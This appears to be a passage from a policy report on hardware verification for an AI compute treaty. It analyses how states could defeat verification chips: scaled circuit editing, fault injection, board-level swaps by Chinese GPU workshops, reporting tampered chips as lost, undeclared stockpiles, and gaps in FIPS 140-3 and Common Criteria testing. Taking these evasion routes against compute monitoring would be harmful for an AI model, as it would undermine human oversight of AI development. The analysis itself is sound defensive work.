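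A trojan in only some chips is less useful if the attacker can't choose where those chips go. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers as randomly as possible. Suppose a host state put a trojan in a batch of 10,000 chips but bought only a tenth of the factory's output. It would receive about 1,000 of them, mixed with untampered ones, and the other 9,000 would go to customers who might examine them. Random assignment doesn't help if every chip contains the trojan.

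### Could a state industrialise the work?

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by capability. Commercial firms trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the logic, for example by modifying firmware that the chip doesn't check properly or disguising one kind of computation as another. Well-funded non-state groups could also carry out some physical attacks, such as voltage glitches or working out a key from a chip's power use, but only on selected chips. States with failure-analysis laboratories could edit circuits, probe them and reverse-engineer whole designs.

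Ansari considers it "economically implausible" even for states to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A compromised supply chain is the more serious danger in Ansari's view, because one backdoor can spread through an entire production run. Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating cost more than compliance for the two weaker tiers of attackers, and should leave detectable evidence when a state cheats.

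Petrie and Aarne think a state that has openly abandoned its commitments could set up systematic processes to disable the verification hardware on many accelerators. They write that whether this would work depends on how often the modifications succeed, what equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes.

Neither side quantifies the editing work, so the figures here are rough. If a simple verification block, with one meter and one signing module, needed a few edits that took a day of machine time, 50 machines running continuously could edit 10,000 chips in 200 days. At $5 million each, the machines would cost $250 million. This is a big project, but not an implausible one for a state that spends billions on AI chips. Petrie's scattered security blocks would take far longer to edit. If each chip needed 5,000 edits at an hour each, it would occupy one machine for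 about 30 weeks and cost $1 million at university rates. The same 50 machines would finish fewer than 90 chips a year, even if they never ruined one.

Ansari's claim holds for a chip that needs thousands of edits but looks too strong for one that needs three. It is also more convincing for a state tampering secretly than for one doing so openly. Very few companies make tools that can edit the most advanced chips, and foreign intelligence agencies would notice an order for 50 of them. A state acting openly wouldn't mind being noticed, but it might not find anyone willing to sell it the machines.

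Ansari has a stronger case for ranking the supply chain as the graver threat, since a trojan in the masks costs nothing extra per chip. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless expect that production would not be the most vulnerable stage. They disagree mostly because they have different supply chains in mind. Aarne and Petrie's would have representatives of each major bloc on site, cameras, random routing of chips to separate test facilities, background checks on staff, and authorised teams trying to break the whole process. An attacker would have to get past several of these at once. Today's chip factories have no such treaty oversight, and a state that makes its own chips might never accept it.

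### What China's GPU workshops can do

Workshops in China already take apart and rebuild large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, which is some evidence of what a state could organise. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies repaired AI chips that the United States had banned from sale to China, mainly H100s and A100s. One Shenzhen firm had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years and started on AI chips in late 2024. By the following summer it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another firm, which had moved from GPU rental into repairs that year, could repair up to 200 a month.

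At their stated capacity, those two companies alone could work on 10,000 chips in about 14 months. The first charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per GPU, so 10,000 jobs would cost $14 million to $28 million. These are the firms' own figures, given anonymously, and "up to" 500 may be well above a normal month. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for these firms' work suggests that their customers disagree.

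The work includes diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, replacing broken parts and testing the result. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent shops that salvage components from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand.

Other workshops appear to operate on an industrial scale. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises a Tom's Hardware report on a leaked video from October 2026, which shows workers removing the processors and memory from gaming cards and soldering them onto cards built for AI servers. The report estimates that they convert thousands of cards a day. This estimate is based on the leaked footage and could be far off, but even at 1,000 a day, they would convert 10,000 chips in ten days.

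None of this work involved editing the circuits inside a chip. The solder contacts under a large processor are typically half a millimetre or more apart, more than 10,000 times the spacing of the closest wires in a 7 nm chip, so a technician who can move a GPU to a new board is no closer to being able to reroute a signal inside it. These GPUs also weren't in enclosures designed to detect tampering.

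The workshops show that board-level attacks could scale. Fitting a memory interposer or a glitching implant, or replacing a monitored network card, is about as difficult as the work they did. If a treaty relied on a guarantee processor mounted beside the AI chip, a workshop could move the AI chip to a board without one, unless the chip was designed not to run without that processor. Petrie and Aarne's expectation looks right for attacks of this kind, and a few private firms scaled up in well under a year. Most of these workers would be unable to tamper with a verification block inside the AI chip itself.

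### The odds of a random inspection

A covert state also has to avoid being caught. Suppose inspectors choose m chips at random from a register. A share f of the registered chips have been tampered with, and inspecting a tampered chip reveals the tampering with probability q. Each inspection then has a probability qf of exposing the cheating and 1 − qf of missing it. The chance that all m inspections miss it is (1 − qf)^m, so the chance of catching the state at least once is about

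1 − (1 − qf)^m

The formula treats each choice as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the stock.

| Tampered share (f) | Chance that an inspection reveals it (q) | Chips inspected (m) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 600 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 300 | 3% |

Inspecting 300 chips is manageable. Even if inspectors destroyed all of them to image their circuits, the chips would cost about $15 million at $50,000 each.

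Sampling works well against a large secret training run. If a country had a million registered chips and tampered with 16,000 of them, f would be 1.6%, and a sample of 300 would have a 99% chance of exposing the tampering, assuming q is 100%. If the country had 10 million chips and tampered with the same 16,000, f would be only 0.16%, and the chance would fall to 38%. Inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips to get back to 99%.

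Aarne and Petrie use the same reasoning for new chips leaving the factory. They suggest testing one device in 1,000 and calculate that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. That assumes the tests always detect a compromised device. If the tests detected it half the time, the chance would be 39%.

Whether a 63% or 78% chance of detection deters a state depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If it gains G by cheating successfully and loses L when caught, a 78% chance deters it as long as L is more than about 0.28 times G. With a 3% chance, L would have to be more than 32 times G. No sample size would deter a state that has openly left the agreement.

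The weakest part of the calculation is q, because the formula assumes that inspections of tampered chips succeed or fail independently. A state that had practised on its own seals might pass every inspection or fail every one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state can tamper without leaving a trace, and that otherwise inspectors notice every tampered chip they check. The average q is still 50%, but with f at 1% and a sample of 300, the chance of detection is about 48% instead of 78%. Inspecting more chips could never raise it above 50%. Inspectors would gain more from adding a different method, such as imaging some of the chips whose seals looked intact, than from checking a thousand more seals.

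### One key, lost chips and hidden stockpiles

Random inspection is very unlikely to catch the theft of one valuable key. If the state took the key from one chip in a stock of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including that chip. Inspection also works poorly when a few doctored devices are enough, such as devices that could secretly pass training updates between supposedly separate clusters. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten such devices among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000. The design has to deal with these cases instead by ensuring that no single chip holds a secret that unlocks the others.

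A host state could avoid even that small risk by reporting the chip lost. Petrie and Aarne suggest that companies could tamper with only a few devices that might plausibly be "lost" or unavailable for inspection. This would work for a state too, because AI chips do fail. If 1.5% of chips failed permanently each year, which is a tenth of the upper estimate for all hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a country with 100,000 chips would have 1,500 failures to report. It could falsely report another 150 without the total looking strange.

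Aarne and Petrie would require owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that each device log when it was switched on and off, and that its owner explain any gaps. These are good rules, but inspectors should also count any chip the host cannot produce against the host. Otherwise the host could wait to see which chips the inspectors picked and report the tampered ones missing. The rules would still need to allow for some losses from fires and real thefts, and a state could falsely report tampered chips as lost up to that limit.

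Undeclared chips are the hardest problem, because f is a share of the register and chips missing from the register can't be selected for inspection. Even if every declared chip were untampered and every inspection perfect, the state could still train a forbidden model on undeclared chips in another building.

Smuggling despite export controls gives some idea of how many chips can escape official notice. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre contained a GB300 NVL72 rack, among Nvidia's most powerful products. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* cites analysts who estimate that up to 1.5 million banned Nvidia chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, have reached China. Their estimate may be too high, and the chips probably belong to many owners. But if 1% of them, or 15,000 chips, were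 as fast as an H100 and ended up in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

To find undeclared chips, the inspecting side would have to look outside the register. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, inspecting data centres for unregistered clusters, and relying on national intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings and front companies. Ansari adds electricity use and infrared images, which can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre. The analysts estimate roughly one kilowatt per chip, so 15,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts before cooling, a noticeable load but one that an existing factory could hide.

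The register could also leave out the wrong chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a treaty could probably exempt consumer GPUs, and they doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. But owners can use these chips outside homes. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that Chinese companies including ByteDance have found they can train AI models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. Workshops are also already moving gaming processors onto server cards, so an exemption based on the product's intended buyer would be easy to abuse. Inspectors would do better to limit how many chips of any type an owner can connect without declaring them.

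## What FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certificates test

How hard a device is to tamper with depends on how well its maker built it. Few buyers have the equipment to test this themselves, so they rely on certificates. The two main certification systems for security hardware are FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian scheme, and Common Criteria, an international framework. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory checks a device against a list of requirements, while a Common Criteria laboratory tries to break the device and scores how difficult that was. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a flexHEG's guarantee processor could be certified through a process similar to FIPS 140-3.

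### Who tests a module

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs messages and protects keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out the standard, which is based on ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard. US federal agencies must follow it when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It does not cover classified information.

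A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its module. The laboratory sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's staff review the report, send back questions, and issue the certificate if the answers satisfy them. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules at some stage of this process.

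Chinese companies use the scheme too. *Cryptographic Testing*, the laboratory atsec's list of its certificates, includes Level 3 hardware from Sansec and Beijing Lianshi Networks. But the US and Canadian governments always make the final decision on certification, so China might not accept the certificates as neutral evidence in a treaty with either country.

Each certificate covers specific versions of a product. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for IBM's 4770 security card, lists ten hardware part numbers and two firmware versions. If a vendor fixes a firmware flaw, it must also get the certificate updated. Until then, customers must choose between the fixed version and the certified one.

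### Where the boundary runs

The vendor also defines the module's cryptographic boundary, the perimeter around the components that the certificate covers. The laboratory doesn't assess anything outside it. If a chipmaker drew the boundary around a verification block's signing circuit and left out the meter, the block could earn a high rating even if the meter had no protection.

Even with the meter inside the boundary, the laboratory would test whether the module protects its secrets and code, not whether the meter counts operations correctly. A treaty would need a separate test of the meter's accuracy.

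The boundary includes firmware as well as hardware. The 4770 appears twice in NIST's queue because IBM offers it with two sets of commands, and each version needs its own review. Separate reviews are sensible because researchers extracted keys from IBM's older 4758 through its commands, never through its enclosure.

### The physical requirements of Levels 1 to 4

FIPS 140-3 grades a module from Level 1 to Level 4 in each of several areas, such as physical security, operator authentication and self-tests. The overall level is the lowest of these grades, so a module's physical security grade can be higher than its overall level. Apple, for example, labels some of its modules "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

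| Level | Physical barrier | Response to tampering | Extreme temperature or voltage | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | None | No requirement | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque covering, with seals or a coating that show tampering | None; someone has to notice the damage | No requirement | No requirement |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating that an attacker is likely to damage badly | Erases unencrypted keys if someone opens a cover or door | Protective circuits or laboratory tests | No requirement |
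| 4 | Detection envelope around the whole module | Erases unencrypted keys if someone penetrates the envelope from any direction | Protective circuits | Vendor must include protection and document it |

Level 4 requires environmental failure protection, meaning circuits that shut the module down or erase its keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. A Level 3 vendor can instead choose environmental failure testing, in which the laboratory pushes the module past that range and confirms that its secrets stay safe.

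FIPS 140-3 Level 1 requires almost no physical protection. In October 2025 atsec recorded a Level 1 certificate for the cryptographic coprocessor in AMD's Zen 5 "Turin" server processors. This is the same kind of security processor that researchers glitched in earlier Epyc chips, and the certificate is not evidence that it would withstand a similar attack.

Only Level 4 requires an envelope like the one IBM's cards use. It is also the only level that requires protection against fault injection, though the standard does not specify how strong a laser or voltage pulse the module must withstand. When the envelope detects an attack, the module must erase its keys but need not destroy itself.

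NIST describes the likely attackers as "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors". These are examples, so the list does not rule out states, but it suggests that NIST mainly had non-state attackers in mind. NIST also says that meeting FIPS 140-3 is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

The requirements are also old. FIPS 140-3 came out in 2019, but its technical content comes from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, which predates the published laser attacks on FPGA keys and the ion-beam attack on antifuses.

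### How far laboratories test for side channels

In a side-channel attack, an attacker works out a secret from a device's physical behaviour, such as its power use, timing or the radio waves it gives off. The attacker doesn't have to open the device or make it malfunction.

The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, covered side-channel attacks under an optional heading, "Mitigation of Other Attacks". IBM's Level 4 certificate for the 4770 lists "N/A" under that heading. The certificate for the older 4769 does too, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* (2021). IBM may well have protected both cards against side channels, but their Level 4 rating, the highest in the standard, isn't evidence that it did.

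FIPS 140-3 made side channels a separate area, "non-invasive security", which NIST describes as the only major change from FIPS 140-2. NIST left the choice of tests to a supporting document, SP 800-140F, but had not approved any when it published that document in 2020. Laboratories therefore had no criteria for passing or failing a module, and vendors commonly listed the area as not applicable. A buyer should check the module's security policy, a public document that comes with the certificate, before assuming that a Level 3 or 4 module has passed a side-channel test.

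ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) describes suitable tests for Levels 3 and 4 that are repeatable and moderate in cost. A typical test of this kind measures a device's power use many times, half with one fixed input and half with random inputs. If average power use differs between the two halves by more than chance would explain, the device is leaking information about its data.

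Whether a device passes a leakage test depends on the number of measurements. Suppose the averages of two groups of measurements differ by 2% of the standard deviation of a single measurement. With n measurements split evenly between the groups, the usual test statistic is about 0.02 × √n / 2, and laboratories often treat anything above 4.5 as a leak. The statistic is about 1 with 10,000 measurements, so the device passes, but about 10 with a million, so the same device fails. A host state could leave its equipment running much longer than a laboratory on a moderate budget.

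ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the new edition of ISO/IEC 19790, adds these tests to its annex on side channels. It also adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation, which could eventually help with hardware trojans and stolen keys. The new edition keeps the four security levels and now defines attestation.

The new edition does not automatically change what US and Canadian laboratories do. FIPS 140-3 refers throughout to the 2012 edition, although under one clause the latest edition applies. Under either edition, NIST can replace the side-channel annex with its own rules, which it does through SP 800-140F.

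### Counting Level 4 devices

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the maximum FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or a smaller company, Private Machines. Fewer probably have a current certificate now, because FIPS 140-2 certificates have expired.

NIST had announced that agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which it would move the certificates to a "Historical List" that agencies are not supposed to buy from. The Level 4 certificates for the IBM 4769 and 4770 were both due to end on that date.

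| Product | Level 4 status | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 | Certificate reached its end date on 21 September |
| IBM 4770 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 | Certificate reached its end date on 21 September; two versions under FIPS 140-3 review on 30 November |
| Private Machines' hardware | Among the four top-rated devices in April 2025 | Not among the 172 modules named in NIST's queue |
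| Utimaco u.trust Anchor CSe | Maker designed the series for Level 4 physical protection | Laboratory answering reviewers' comments on 30 November |

The number of Level 4 devices with an active certificate in December 2026 is therefore uncertain and could be zero. NIST's queue lists nine other modules without naming them, and it doesn't show what level each vendor is seeking. Private Machines may already have a newer certificate. Utimaco's product may not be certified at Level 4 overall, since the company describes only its physical protection as Level 4. A different Utimaco series has already passed at Level 3 (*u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*).

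An expired certificate doesn't make a card easier to open. The IBM 4770's mesh was the same on 20 September, before its certificate expired, and on 22 September, after it had. But if a treaty had required a current Level 4 certificate, there could have been no eligible hardware for months, for purely administrative reasons.

Level 4 has always been rare. Most certificates atsec has recorded since 2022 are at Level 1, and the only ones at Level 4 are for IBM's two cards. None of the Level 4 products named here is an AI chip or contains one.

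### How Common Criteria scores an attack

A Common Criteria evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the vendor describes the product, what it must protect and which threats it must resist. A laboratory then examines the design and tries to attack the product. A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the work and issues the certificate.

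Vendors usually advertise an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, documents and development process. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, rates resistance to attack from 1 to 5. A product passes AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds no practical attack that someone with "high" attack potential could carry out.

Laboratories in the European Union use a points system to measure attack potential for smartcards and similar chips. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the scores. The laboratory separately scores the work of developing an attack and the work of repeating it on another unit, then adds the two totals.

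| Factor | Range | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | None to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public to known by only a few people | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Samples | Under 10 to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of bespoke tool | 0–7 | 0–8 |
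| Special test samples | Not needed to never leaving the developer | 0–9 | Not used |

Special test samples are chips with some defences switched off, or with keys the laboratory already knows. They save time, but the laboratory has to add points for using them because a real attacker would struggle to get such chips.

Equipment scores depend mainly on price. Tools costing up to €10,000, such as a voltage-glitching station, are "standard"; those costing up to €200,000, such as a high-end laser station, are "specialized"; and more expensive tools, such as a high-end focused ion beam, are "bespoke".

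To pass AVA_VAN.5, a product must have no known practical attack that scores below 31. It then counts as resistant to attackers with high attack potential. The thresholds for the lower grades are 25 for "moderate", 21 for "enhanced-basic" and 16 for "basic". GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, still listed these thresholds in May 2026.

This method covers a much wider range of attacks than FIPS 140-3. Laboratories must consider chip editing, fault injection, side channels, leftover test features and weak random number generators. In one of ENISA's examples, an attacker lowers the supply voltage just as a chip increments a monotonic counter. The chip may then store the new value so weakly that the attacker can roll the counter back, which would matter a great deal to a meter.

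### Scoring a laser attack

Suppose a laboratory finds that a laser pulse makes a verification block accept a licence with a false signature. An expert needs three weeks to find where and when to fire the laser, using a document that the chipmaker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. After that, a competent technician can repeat the attack in a few hours.

The chipmaker then adds light sensors and random delays. An expert now needs three months, about 20 chips and confidential design files to develop the attack, and another expert needs two weeks to repeat it. Both cases are invented, but the points follow ENISA's tables.

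| Factor | Original: develop | Original: repeat | Improved: develop | Improved: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 18 | 14 |

The original design scores 22, an enhanced-basic rating, so it fails AVA_VAN.5. The improved design scores 32 and passes, provided the laboratory finds no easier attack. The laser attack still works on the improved design. Its "high" rating means that an attacker needs one or two experts, a few months, some confidential files and a laser station costing less than €200,000.

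Publishing the design files would remove the four points for knowledge and lower the improved design's score to 28, which is too low for AVA_VAN.5. An open-source guarantee processor would have to make up those points elsewhere, for instance by making the attack slower or more destructive. This drop is a quirk of the scoring and a weak argument for secrecy, since a host state could well obtain the files anyway.

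The scoring system does penalise some class breaks heavily. If an attacker extracts a master key shared by every unit, ENISA's guidance generally awards no points for repeating the attack, because the key already works everywhere. If the 18 points of development work on the improved design had exposed such a key, the product would rate only as basic.

However, the score for repeating an attack covers only one more unit, so it is similar for an attacker who needs a single key and one who has to alter 16,000 chips. The formula F + nc from the last section describes that difference better.

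The way samples are counted can also overstate a product's resistance to an attacker who can afford to destroy many of them. For chips made in very large quantities, ENISA classes an attack as "not practical" once it takes 2,000 samples to develop or 500 to repeat. The product then gets a high rating against that attack, even if the rest of the attack is easy. At $50,000 per AI chip, 2,000 samples would cost $100 million, which a state might be willing to pay.

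Laboratories also have limited time. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. With good measurements, evaluators can estimate how much longer an attack would take, but they can't score an attack that nobody has thought of.

ENISA's smartcard rules would be an awkward fit for a sealed AI server. A companion document, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers larger devices in protective enclosures and would be a better starting point for a flexHEG.

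### The Infineon flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Secure chips from Infineon, one of the biggest manufacturers, had a serious flaw for 14 years. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how to extract a private signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, by measuring the electromagnetic radiation from its Infineon chip. NinjaLab, Roche's company, writes that the flaw went unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

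The flaw was in Infineon's software for ECDSA, a common signature method. To sign a message, the chip picks a secret random number k and computes

s = (h + rd) / k (mod n)

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, r is a number derived from k, and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who sees a signature and its message knows every value except d and k. The chip must therefore keep k secret, because an attacker who learns it can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

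d = (sk − h) / r (mod n)

Infineon's chips divided by k in several steps whose timing depended on k. Roche could measure that timing from the chip's electromagnetic radiation and use it to work out k.

Roche first studied the software on a similar Infineon chip in a programmable card from another company, Feitian. This is the "develop, then repeat" pattern that ENISA's scoring assumes. The same weakness affected newer Infineon products, including chips that protect encryption keys in computers. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security company NCC Group's work to reproduce the attack.

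Infineon marketed the chip family in the YubiKey as suitable for certification up to EAL6+, according to Roche's *EUCLEAK* conference slides. A certificate at AVA_VAN.5 means that one laboratory, in a few months, found no practical attack scoring 30 or less. It does not guarantee that the chip has no flaws or that it will resist attacks discovered later.

But those limits don't fully excuse the evaluations' failure, because laboratories are supposed to examine side-channel attacks on signing keys. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some BSI-certified products had the flaw and needed recertification, because they met the security criteria only with updated software. That implies the attack was easy enough that the products would fail the criteria without the update.

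If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95^80, or under 2%. This suggests that either each evaluation's chance was below 5% or the evaluations were not independent. The lack of independence probably explains much of the result. When a company builds a product on a certified chip, ENISA's rules direct the laboratory to rely on the chip's earlier evaluation and not to repeat it, so one early mistake can pass into many later certificates. The 80 misses are therefore probably weaker evidence against the laboratories than 80 independent failures would be.

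NinjaLab had already used a similar side-channel attack in 2021 to clone Google's Titan security key, which contained an NXP chip from a family last certified in 2015. In both cases the weakness was in the chipmaker's cryptographic software, and the attacker needed physical access to the device, which a host state would have.

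## Matching certification levels to a treaty's adversary

A state could use several attacks that these certificates barely cover, although a treaty rule requiring every verification block to have one would be easy to write. In the table, "partly" means that a scheme has a relevant requirement or test that a state might still get around.

| Attack | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | FIPS 140-3 Level 4 | AVA_VAN.5 | What a treaty would need in addition |
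|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit editing | Partly: strong enclosure or coating | Partly: envelope that detects entry | Yes, for an attack repeated once | An estimate of the cost of editing thousands of chips; random inspections |
| Optical probing | Partly, for the same reason | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, for an attack repeated once | Tests on the AI chip itself; a different key in every chip |
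| Fault injection | No | Partly: vendor must include protection | Yes, for an attack repeated once | Long automated attacks in the laboratory; searches for implants |
| Memory-bus attack | Only if the memory is inside the boundary | Only if the memory is inside the boundary | Only if the security target includes it | Keys and counters that never leave the chip |
| Foundry trojan | No | No | No | Imaging of randomly chosen chips |
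| Sabotaged design | Only flaws that break a listed requirement | Only flaws that break a listed requirement | Partly: evaluators look for exploitable flaws | Design and review by both sides |
| Stolen signing key | Partly: erases keys if someone opens a cover | Partly: erases keys if someone penetrates the envelope | Partly: covers theft from the chip | Keys that each chip generates itself; several parties to approve each licence |
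| Substituted chips | No | No | No | A register, marks that are hard to copy, and repeated visits |

FIPS 140-3 deals with circuit editing and optical probing by keeping the attacker away from the chip. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 requires a laboratory to try these attacks on bare silicon, so a state that gets through the enclosure may face untested defences. Level 3's voltage requirements do not cover very short pulses, and Level 4 requires protection against them but sets no minimum strength. AVA_VAN.5 covers circuit editing, optical probing and short voltage pulses, but not the cost of repeating these attacks on thousands of chips.

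A memory-bus attack can fall outside every certification scheme. TEE.fail attacked the wires between a processor and its memory modules, and a vendor can exclude those wires from the certified product.

The schemes also depend heavily on the vendor's honesty. A laboratory tests samples that the vendor supplies and does not normally compare the finished circuit with the layout, so a trojan with a rare trigger would pass. Common Criteria evaluations can include checks on development and production sites, which might stop a rogue employee but not a company acting on its government's orders. Evaluators have a better chance of finding a deliberate design flaw than a trojan, since they already look for exploitable mistakes. But about 80 evaluations missed an accidental flaw in Infineon's software, and a saboteur would make a deliberate one harder to find.

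All three ratings give some protection to a signing key inside the device, but none covers a copy someone took at the factory or a licence issuer's key held elsewhere. A certificate names a product version, so it doesn't show that the chip in a particular server is that product.

### An owner with years to practise

Because an AI chip's owner could be its attacker, O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest today's secure memories, counters and trusted execution environments before anyone relies on them for verification.

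ENISA's scoring allows for an attacker who owns the device. But it gives no extra points for time beyond four months, and an attack that needs 1,500 samples gets no more points than one that needs 150. Suppose several experts need five months, confidential design files, a high-end ion beam and 150 chips to develop an attack, and one expert can then repeat it in two weeks on the same machine. By ENISA's tables, that attack scores about 41 points, so the chip would pass AVA_VAN.5 even though the attack would be a small project for a state.

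O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regularly replacing chips could limit how long attackers have to break them. They assume that AI chips last about three years, or that new generations arrive every two, and that each generation fixes the last one's flaws. That last assumption is optimistic, since the Infineon flaw persisted for 14 years across several products. Old chips also keep working unless the treaty requires the host to retire them. A short-lived certificate would be useful only if renewing it required a new attempt to break the chip.

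### Approving a design and trusting a unit

Certifying a design is enough when the maker and the buyer both want a genuine product. A host state might prefer a doctored one, so inspectors need evidence about each chip as well as its design.

Aarne and Petrie would start with safeguards in the factory. Some machines could be locked to the approved design, so that making anything else would require permission from a representative of the international body. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Testers would also trigger the self-disabling mechanism in a small random sample of finished devices to see whether it works.

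After delivery, the host could move an AI chip to another board. O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not run in a new combination. Pairing would help against workshops like those that rebuild graphics cards in China. It would also add another check for an attacker to glitch, so the pairing circuit would need the same testing as the meter.

### Erased keys and working chips

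A Level 4 module only has to erase its keys when it detects tampering, but a state that has left a treaty wants the computing power, so the tamper response has to destroy the chip. Besides fuses and nanothermite, O'Gara and colleagues list acid released onto the silicon and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

A treaty standard would therefore have to test whether the chip can still compute after the alarm. If the mechanism disabled 299 chips in a row, the laboratory could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05. At $50,000 a chip, the test would cost about $15 million. At a 1% failure rate, a country with 100,000 chips would keep about 1,000 that still worked, far too few for the training run of 16,000 chips described earlier. These figures hold only for the conditions tested. An attacker who first cooled the enclosure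 or drained its capacitors might make the mechanism fail nearly every time, so testers would have to attack the mechanism as well as trigger it.

### Whose laboratory decides?

The US and Canadian governments issue FIPS certificates, which a rival would have reason to doubt. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST withdrew in 2014, is the stronger reason for suspicion. DES had a short key, but the NSA's changes protected it against an attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered. An American negotiator would have similar doubts about a Chinese certificate.

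Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, several member states, or both do the testing. If each side used its own laboratory, a state could reject sound designs just to cause delay. The parties could require a laboratory to demonstrate an attack before it blocked a design, but a state with a good attack might prefer to approve the design and use the attack later. Separate laboratories protect each side against the other's incompetence or favouritism, but they do not force either side to reveal what its intelligence services know.

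### Secret defences and joint scrutiny

Petrie and Aarne suggest that makers of security modules keep their defences secret because physical security favours the attacker. This secrecy is worth much less under a treaty because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the main attackers would be the participating states, which would presumably know how the system works anyway. They make this argument about production oversight, but it applies equally to a jointly designed enclosure. Hiding the design would mostly keep it from independent researchers, one of whom found the Infineon flaw.

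*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, however, that research on verification could guide evaders. A smuggler or a company outside the agreement might learn something from a published design that the treaty's parties already knew. The parties should at least share everything with each other. Aarne and Petrie propose giving outside security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, which would provide much of the benefit of openness even if some documents stayed private.

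### Certification as a minimum

Certificates still have some value despite these mismatches. A certificate shows that someone other than the vendor has tested the product against known requirements, which can rule out very weak designs.

Suppose, for example, that an expert needed just under a month to develop the $42 attack on AMD's security processor, and that a competent technician could repeat it within a day using cheap equipment and no confidential information. The attack would score about 16 on ENISA's scale, barely enough for a "basic" rating. A verification block with the same weakness would fail AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory found the attack. The state would then have to use a slower or more expensive attack.

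Existing certificates would also save time at the start. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on current technology. They doubt commercial designs would be good enough in the long run, because chip companies rush to release products and buyers struggle to judge their security.

O'Gara and colleagues go further and propose FIPS-inspired standards for AI hardware, with routine audits against them. The standards could resemble FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4, with added requirements for side channels and high-performance chips. The proposal is only an outline, but the additions are well chosen, because laboratories have little experience of sealing a chip that gives off more than a kilowatt of heat, or of measuring the leakage from a small security circuit while the rest of the chip runs at full power.

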